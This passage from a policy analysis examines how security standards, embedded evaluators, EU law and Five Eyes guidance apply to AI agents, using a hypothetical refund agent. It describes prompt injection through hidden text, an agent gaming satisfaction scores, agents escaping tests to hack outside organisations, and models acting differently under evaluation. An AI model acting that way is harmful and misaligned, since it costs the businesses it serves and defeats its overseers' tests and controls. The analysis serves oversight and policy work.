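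Six researchers each read the tax standard line by line and independently recorded possible problems. Smaller groups then did the same for the other two standards. The researchers dropped any problem they couldn't all agree on, leaving 148. Of these, 81 were in the tax standard, which has 309 security controls. Four compliance experts then assessed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered another 10 plausible elsewhere, and rejected 3.

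Some of the problems were outdated rules. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down, so an organisation could have been more secure by ignoring the rule. Other problems were gaps or vague wording. The standard required a review after any "significant change" without saying what was significant or who should do the review. Under a rule like that, a company could change its agent's model and decide that the change was insignificant.

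One of the low-risk findings looks more important now than it did in 2020. The tax standard limited people's access to data by their "need to know" but had no equivalent limit for machines, so a company that followed it literally would have had no reason to restrict an AI agent's access. The two experts who assessed this finding worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, which applied least privilege to its automated accounts anyway, but they thought the problem could exist at other organisations.

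All four experts had seen auditors use compliance documents as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists the documents were never meant to be used that way. The New York compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax audit.

The researchers gave the experts mostly higher-risk problems, so the 73% confirmation rate may not apply to the rest. The New York experts also thought the problems were less likely to cause harm than the researchers did, though the two groups largely agreed about severity. The study shows that a company can comply perfectly and still have serious weaknesses. Auditors certified that the retailer Target, for example, met the credit card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. But the study didn't compare breaches at compliant and non-compliant organisations, so compliance may still do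 a lot of good.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ISO/IEC 27001. That standard leaves more of the details to companies, so it is less likely to impose an outdated password rule, but companies can also more easily write vague requirements for themselves.

In a follow-up, *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals from six US sectors that provide essential services. Only 10 believed compliance programmes were enough to establish even baseline security, and 37 said their organisations did more than the programmes required. Common additions included multi-factor authentication and periodic reviews of who had access to what. The researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts and relied on participants' descriptions of their own workplaces, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, many people responsible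 for compliance don't seem to regard it as sufficient.

So a retailer could usefully ask the agent's maker what it does that no standard requires. A maker that regularly tests its agent by attacking it will be able to answer.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, finds that security standards and frameworks for AI have multiplied, but regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance. Some AI risks, such as training data poisoning, don't fit existing audit procedures. Research on AI standards has so far mostly described these problems.

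*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for AI that controls physical machines. Its method keeps the original verdict of an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit finding and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the system itself is protected. The paper demonstrates this on a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. The method is a reasonable way to stop people from reading too much into a certificate, but applying it to a past incident can't show that it would have prevented anything. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have fewer AI failures.

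### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Other outside evaluators examine how AI models behave. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, now had a team inside the company with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing models and to own no shares in the company they are evaluating.

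Certification auditors also visit offices and interview staff, but they mainly check a management system against a standard. METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools to investigate risks directly. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, explains why this access matters. Outside evaluators often received only the finished model shortly before its release, but some of the most serious problems may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, which ISO auditors also examine, as on the model itself.

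The evaluators' reports can still leave readers with little evidence to check. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

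About two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older and apparently worse terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, which is less surprising given that evaluators with less access have fewer secrets to reveal. Better access improves evaluators' judgement, but the public has to take more of that judgement on trust.

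OpenAI followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such delays are normal for software vulnerabilities, because early publication helps attackers, but there is less reason to delay a finding that the company's own tests are poor.

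| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | Public reports, including an account of the conditions and limits of the work |
| Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* | Staff on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Findings go to both OpenAI and the public |

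Critics compared these terms with a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet the commitment, but praised the choice of assessors and welcomed work that OpenAI had allowed voluntarily. Both reactions seem fair, since assessors can review a set of tests in six weeks but can hardly learn what a large company isn't testing.

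Transluce's review is the most relevant to the overgenerous refund. Transluce will investigate how well OpenAI's tests detect several kinds of behaviour, including reward hacking, specification gaming by a model that pursues a reward or score. The refund agent does much the same with its satisfaction scores. A finding that OpenAI's tests miss reward hacking would be a better warning to the retailer than anything in an ISO certificate. But neither Transluce nor METR will look at the retailer's agent, and a model that behaves well in OpenAI's tests might behave differently after weeks of being rewarded for generous refunds.

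Outside evaluators may come to work like ordinary auditors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, drawing on audit practice in other high-stakes industries. A SOC 2 auditor also starts from the company's own statements. The approach would suit a claim such as "our agents do not break a customer's written policy to improve a score". As with SOC 2, its weakness is that a developer could leave out the claims it isn't sure about.

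Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

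The pledge is voluntary. As Anthropic describes it, the companies can choose auditors or evaluators, and it is unclear what those people may see or publish. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. Another company could perhaps hire an accounting firm to review its paperwork and make the same claim. The timetable also puts auditors in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to decide for themselves what to check.

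## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

A company following a pledge, a control catalogue or an ISO standard decides for itself which of its agent's safeguards match which requirement. EU legislators did one such mapping themselves in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which treats certain AI products that meet that Act's security requirements as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. How useful this is for an agent depends on whether the agent falls under either law and how much of the AI Act counts as "cybersecurity".

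### Secure by design as a legal duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to accounting programs. It excludes some products with their own security rules, such as medical devices and cars. The Act is the compulsory counterpart of CISA's pledge. A manufacturer that breaks its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

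Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act sets out the essential requirements. Under Part I, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and, where relevant, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, logs of important activity and ways of limiting the damage from an incident. Part II covers the manufacturer's processes. The manufacturer must list the software components it uses, test regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and run a vulnerability disclosure policy. These Part II duties normally last at least five years.

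For an agent, the duties to control access and limit damage matter most, because CISA's pledge has no equivalent. A maker that sold the refund agent with no spending cap would have trouble explaining how it had limited the damage from a refund triggered by prompt injection.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply. The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Prompt injection is well known, and nobody can remove it from a model that reads strangers' messages, so on a strict reading no agent built on such a model could lawfully be sold. A manufacturer would presumably answer that the weakness isn't exploitable in its product because the gateway blocks the $10,000 payment and the sealed environment protects the keys. That answer is reasonable for those two harms, but an attacker can still try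 to get $149 they aren't owed. Authorities will probably have to accept some remaining risk, since the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers assess their own products, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Products listed as "important" face stricter procedures. The closest entry to an AI agent on that list is the general-purpose virtual assistant for smart homes, so the maker of a refund agent would normally assess its own product.

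### Reporting to the authorities

The reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, and covers products that were already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to warn the responsible national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

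If the refund agent is a covered product, the injected refund triggers this duty, because an attacker has exploited a weakness in the agent to obtain money and access keys. The maker can't postpone its final report indefinitely on the grounds that prompt injection has no fix, since a tighter gateway counts as a workaround.

The overgenerous refund would almost certainly go unreported. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has exploited it. A severe incident doesn't require a malicious actor, but it must involve malicious code or affect the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data or functions. An agent that deleted a shop's old records to free up storage might qualify even though nobody attacked it, but one that issued too many refunds and recorded them accurately would not.

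### An agent sold as a cloud service

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, but many agents are services that customers use over the internet. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, a remote service counts as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service, and the product's manufacturer designed the service's software or had someone else design it.

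If the retailer's staff and customers reach the refund agent only through a web browser, there is probably no product for the Cyber Resilience Act to cover. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says such services "may" be excluded. If the maker also sells the retailer a till program whose refund button calls the agent, the Act covers both the program and the agent.

For the retailer's own shopping app, whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a refund agent depends on who is responsible for the agent's design. The app is a product, so the Act covers an agent that the retailer built or commissioned to handle refunds in it. If the retailer instead rents a ready-made agent and connects it to the app, the recitals exclude the agent because it is a cloud service designed outside the retailer's responsibility. The coverage differs even though the customer sees the same refund screen and an attacker can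 send the same message in both cases.

DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, says in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the law's conflicting language has confused the industry. It asks the Commission to state explicitly that cloud services do not by themselves qualify as products. This would settle the browser case, but it would also confirm that a maker could avoid the Act by replacing its program with a web page.

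The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report incidents. It regulates the organisation, much as ISO/IEC 27001 certifies one, and generally covers only medium-sized and larger companies. A start-up with 20 employees and a few million euros in revenue could sell a browser-based refund agent to shops across Europe without falling under NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act.

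### What Article 12 maps

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that are also "high-risk" AI systems under the AI Act. According to Prighter's online copy of the provision, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, the law treats such a product as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product meets Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I, the manufacturer's processes meet Part II, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

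The match is not automatic, because the condition about the declaration must also be met. According to the AI Act's recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to change an AI system's behavior, including AI-specific attacks such as poisoning training data, so a company that has dealt only with passwords and patches should not qualify. But for most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets companies assess their own systems, so the company that writes the declaration may be the only one to check it before the product goes on sale.

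Legislators restated the rule in the AI Act when they amended it in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this is meant to make the connection between the two laws more visible without changing their relationship.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act begins "Without prejudice to the requirements relating to accuracy and robustness", so a product that meets every security requirement in the Act may still need separate proof that it is accurate and robust.

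### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle.

| Part of Article 15 | What the provider must do | Does Article 12 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions for use | No |
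| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise when it interacts with people | No |
| Cybersecurity | Make the system resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance | Yes, on the conditions above |

Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between accidental faults, such as noise on a line, and deliberate attacks by an intruder. Article 15 of the AI Act covers both, but under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a company can reuse its security evidence only for the requirements on attacks.

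The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so none of this applies to it as it stands. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses including scoring exams, sorting job applications, remote biometric identification and credit scoring that may deny someone a loan, but it does not list deciding refunds. The agent's maker therefore has no Article 15 duty to satisfy, and Article 12 is no use to it. The AI Act still requires companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI, but that would not prevent either of the two failures.

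If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, Article 15 would apply, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. The two failures can then be reconsidered under that article.

Suppose first that a customer uploads a payslip containing hidden text with an instruction to approve her. She is an unauthorised third party exploiting a vulnerability, so this is a cybersecurity failure. If the maker has met the conditions of Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, its evidence under that Act covers the failure.

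In the second case, the retailer tells the agent to raise satisfaction scores. Because approved customers leave better reviews, the agent begins to approve people who can't afford the payments. Nobody has attacked the system, so the cybersecurity part doesn't apply, and the accuracy part fits better. If the instructions for use state that the agent applies the lending rules correctly 98% of the time, and after two months it does so 80% of the time, the system no longer performs as stated. An assessor could measure this by checking a sample of approvals against the rules, including approvals made after the agent had received feedback.

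Robustness is more debatable. A regulator could argue that the approvals are errors arising from the agent's interaction with people. The maker could reply that the agent made no error in pursuing the target the retailer gave it. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce harmful feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. That description fits the problem fairly well, but the duty covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. An agent that updates its model from customer reviews clearly does, but it is less clear whether an agent does if it only rereads a file of past scores and its model never changes.

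The AI Act also requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale for high-risk systems, whether or not an attacker is involved. It therefore addresses the lending version of the overgenerous refund, but requires different evidence from what a security team has on file. Recording Article 15 as covered by the Cyber Resilience Act would be wrong, because that Act covers only the article's cybersecurity requirements, not those for accuracy and robustness.

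### Dates and unfinished standards

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
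| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| December 11, 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including Article 12 |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The National Law Review gives August 2, 2026 as the original date for uses such as credit scoring, so makers of these systems have gained 16 months. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect nine days after the AI Act duty it is supposed to help them meet, according to the dates that the law firm Hannes Snellman lists for the Cyber Resilience Act. The gap will matter little in practice, but a careful maker shouldn't plan to rely on Article 12 on the day the duty begins.

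Late standards were one reason for the postponement, and the European Union says they helped make compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Both laws state their requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness, and leave the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. No standard for Article 15 of the AI Act seems to have been cited yet.

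The standards bodies are drafting one document on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity, so assessors will probably treat the two areas separately, as Article 15 does. The cybersecurity document has more established test methods to build on.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar timetable problem. In 2025 the Commission requested 41 standards, with the last due at the end of October 2027. If the last ones arrive on time, manufacturers will have about six weeks to apply them before the Act takes full effect.

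### Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a set threshold, have further duties under Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* summarises these duties as risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident reporting and cybersecurity measures.

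Here the AI Act does address harm without an attacker. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission told Tech Policy Press that these providers must assess and reduce risks including loss of control over a model. They have a separate cybersecurity duty to protect the model from thieves and intruders, so a provider could guard its model very well against theft and still break the law by neglecting what the model might do on its own.

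These duties would hardly help the retailer, because a systemic risk has to be large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A few thousand euros in improper refunds at one shop doesn't qualify. If a model that runs agents at 50,000 shops tended to put customer ratings before company policy, that might be a better candidate, but someone would first have to notice that the shops had the same problem.

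Who would supervise the refund agent depends on whether the company selling it also made its model. The July amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google sold a refund agent running on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a Gemini-based agent sold by a small software company.

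The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since August 10, that sets out how providers must give access to a model and how independent experts take part in evaluations. An evaluation under these rules could go much further than an ISO audit because the Commission can test the model itself.

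### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's first major use of these powers concerns agents that escaped from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. EU officials told reporters, in a story carried by Euronext, that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. The AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

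*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first round of requests to providers of the most advanced models. One of the three topics was security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The requests thus treat containing a provider's own model as a security question.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the AI Act.

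### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this rules out an investigation. He told Euronews that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

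A Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why regulators should care about such tests, but it is a weak reading of the law. The exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model, and it doesn't mention effects. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident doesn't obviously fit that definition, so the exclusion may not help the Commission.

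The Commission's argument from the systemic-risk duties is stronger. It told Tech Policy Press that these duties apply from the start of the main training run until the provider retires the model. The text gives this some support, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, which can happen before training ends. Legislators evidently expected some duties to begin before release. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

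How a company was using the model may also matter. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. By OpenAI's account, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, which implies that other models took part. If any of those were already on sale in the EU, the exemption would be much harder to claim for them. The recitals also free a provider's own model from the duties only when its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights, and it is hard to call the use purely internal when it involved breaking into another organisation's computers.

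The Commission's position isn't entirely consistent. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report the AI Act required about an earlier escape from testing, in May. If the Act required that report, it already applied to an incident during a test, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce it in the testing phase.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its provider is still testing. He attributes this to the AI Act's origins as product legislation, with concepts such as "placing on the market". The Cyber Resilience Act is also product legislation, which is why moving a refund agent from an app to a browser can take it out of that Act's scope.

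A successful investigation would also need a useful remedy. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, but the provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. Pandit suggested that regulators specify safeguards instead, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems. An inspector could check such a limit much as they would check a refund agent's sealed environment, by trying to open a connection from inside.

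## The Five Eyes guidance and the dispute over reusing security frameworks

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* makes the most direct official case for handling AI agents within existing security frameworks. Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published this guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is advice, so a company can follow it but can't be certified for doing so.

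### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. The last column applies each one to the refund agent.

| Category | What can go wrong | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A hidden instruction and a high spending limit lead to a $10,000 payment |
| Design and configuration | A company adds components without vetting them, or checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker breaks into a scheduling tool and gets from there to the refund system |
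| Behaviour | An agent finds loopholes, misreads instructions, deceives people or obeys an attacker | The agent gives improper refunds to raise satisfaction scores |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Another agent wrongly reports that the goods came back, and the refund agent believes it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an action to its cause | The logs show a late refund but not which agent or setting led to it |

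The overgenerous refund belongs under behaviour, as a case of what the agencies call specification gaming. In their example, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. That leaves the system open to attack, whereas the refund agent's mistake only loses money.

Most of the longer scenarios that illustrate the categories also involve attackers. In the behaviour scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. Malicious actors also cause the harm in the privilege and design scenarios. Only the accountability scenario, in which several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, has no attacker.

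### Low-risk tasks and prerequisites

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to widen its powers in stages as evaluations justify it. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent. A retailer could pay refunds that clearly meet its policy through an ordinary web form and send the unusual ones to staff. That would eliminate both test failures, but the retailer would then have much less reason to buy the agent.

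The guidance contains no threshold for "low-risk". The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A retailer should classify a refund task by how much the agent could pay out before anyone would notice, as well as by the size of each payment. It might reasonably call the task low-risk based on the small impact of a single $149 refund, but 200 improper refunds of that size in a week would cost it almost $30,000.

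An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. Most of the items would apply to any software: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on suppliers and a rehearsed incident plan. An assessor could check these for the refund agent without knowing anything about language models.

Two of the prerequisites are harder to assess. One is designing the system so that staff can detect signs of deception, which ordinary software such as an accounting program rarely needs. The other is using only components that the owner "fully understands". Read literally, this would rule out every agent the guidance covers, because nobody fully understands a large language model. The agencies themselves write that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee. They probably mean that an owner should know what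 a component can affect, since they mention external effects and the processes it may trigger. An assessor could check that by asking the retailer to list every system its agent can change and comparing the list with the agent's permissions.

### The argument, premise by premise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for existing frameworks in a single paragraph. Its steps are roughly these:

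- AI systems are IT systems, because they run on software and hardware, use networks and interact with other digital services.
- They therefore face many of the same threats as other IT systems.
- As organisations build AI into their ordinary work, the distinction between AI risks and other security risks increasingly disappears.
- Established frameworks already contain proven principles for managing such risks, including secure by design, defence in depth (several overlapping layers of protection), access management, monitoring and incident response.
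- Organisations should therefore deal with the security of agents inside those frameworks, and not as a separate discipline.

AI systems are plainly IT systems, and the injected refund shows why that matters, since a spending cap and an isolated environment prevent most of the damage. But this premise only supports the claim that agents face *many* of the same threats. A bank's loan-pricing program is also an IT system. The bank's security team protects it from intruders, while its credit specialists judge whether it is lending to the wrong people. Whether software is secure and whether it makes good decisions are separate questions, and both apply to a refund agent.

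The word "proven" also needs qualifying, because organisations proved these principles on conventional software and human users. The agencies add that an agent's autonomy and complexity can amplify conventional cyber risks. That is a good reason to apply conventional safeguards more carefully, but it doesn't show that they work against new risks.

The conclusion is easier to defend as advice about who should do the work. The people who already review access and respond to incidents should do so for agents too, and should add new practices to the existing framework as they learn. This reading doesn't require the framework to be sufficient already, and the agencies say they expect security practices to evolve.

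### What the agencies concede

The agencies also describe the relevant standards as immature and point to gaps in security tools for agents. They write that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. The difficulty of applying NIST's rules of behaviour and sanctions to the refund agent is consistent with this. Widely used threat lists, such as MITRE ATLAS and an earlier list from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

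The agencies also make a more damaging concession, that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal, hide their intentions, or act differently when someone is evaluating them. They add that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An assessor who tests 200 refund requests assumes that the agent will treat real customers the same way. If it behaves better during tests, her results are misleading, though her test of the spending cap would still be valid.

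The agencies recommend relying on existing frameworks but admit that these are inadequate. Only their advice on low-risk tasks reconciles the two positions. Existing frameworks are the best tools available, but they may fail, so an organisation shouldn't give an agent any task where failure would be serious. The agencies nearly say this in their conclusion, where they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency until standards mature.

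A company can't fairly quote the paragraph on existing frameworks to support using an agent that approves mortgages, because without the restriction to low-risk tasks, the agencies' concessions count against its case.

Some of the recommendations would also do little about the overgenerous refund. The agencies want operators to look for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. The refund agent would pass, because its managers approved the objective of raising satisfaction scores. Having redundant agents check each other's work could fail if they share a model and a target. The agencies' advice to test for specification gaming is more promising, provided the test includes the satisfaction target.

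### What system-theoretic analysis adds

The agencies recommend looking for problems by starting with the whole system. They argue that an agent's security risks often come from interactions between models, people, data and tools, so checking each component separately isn't enough. They name System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that engineers use to prevent accidents.

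A team using STPA on the refund agent would first list the losses it wants to avoid, such as paying refunds that the policy forbids. Next, it would draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers set the agent's target and limits, the agent sends payments to the gateway, and satisfaction scores flow back to the agent. For each instruction in the diagram, the team would ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could cause a loss. For example, the agent could pay a refund before the goods come back. Finally, the team would work out how each of these cases could happen.

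A hidden instruction and the satisfaction target are both possible causes, so the same analysis can find both failures. The team might also notice that the agent gets feedback from customers after every refund but never from the warehouse. Testing the model, the gateway and the database separately could easily miss this fault in the design of the whole system.

The agencies also recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating incidents. Investigators using it would ask why the system as a whole allowed weeks of improper refunds, which should lead them to examine both the agent and the managers who chose the target.

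Neither method can show how often an agent will misbehave, and the results depend on what the team thinks to include. But both can fit into an existing regime. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, lets a company choose its own method of risk assessment, so the retailer could use STPA and give the auditor the results. The agencies suggest using these methods for safety and security together. Of their recommendations, this one would probably help most with the overgenerous refund. It comes from accident prevention, which can explain failures that don't involve an attacker.

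### NIST asks the public

Four months before the guidance appeared, CAISI sought public comment on reuse through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI asked which security frameworks were most relevant to agents, how widely companies had adopted them, whether existing best practices might be inappropriate in some ways, and what other fields could contribute. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as one that pays refunds, so it excluded ordinary chatbots.

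Published counts of the replies differ. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported more than 930 comments on the docket in March. In slides from May, NIST (2026) reported over 500 responses and said they would inform the planned overlay for agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reported over 80 substantive ones in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the replies for the Technology Policy Institute.

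NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose novel threats, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. The disagreement is over how much adaptation is necessary, and whether the result would still be security.

### Who wanted existing frameworks extended

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common position in the replies was to extend NIST's existing frameworks. They list Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade associations and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, among those who wanted NIST to add to its frameworks for agents rather than create a parallel one. NIST (2026) had received more than 1,400 comments on its Cyber AI Profile, which similarly confirmed that organisations wanted practical guidance built on existing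 cybersecurity practices.

Industry groups also had commercial reasons to favor reusing existing frameworks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, which represents technology companies, and two banking associations asked NIST to add its advice on agents to existing publications. TechNet warned that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best. The banking groups wanted voluntary guidance that would help them show regulators they were complying, without prescribing one way to do it.

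Many of the same organisations described agents as fundamentally different from other software. BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents' unpredictability makes them hard to govern with rule-based security controls. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that others, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Elastic, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. These views are compatible, because a rule can limit what an agent pays even if nobody can predict its decisions. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited attacks that had got past models' defences more than 90% of the time, which is a reason to want such a layer.

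The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, was more cautious about what anyone can currently verify. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls agent security a nascent field and says agents remain hard to evaluate for both safety and security problems.

### Who wanted something new

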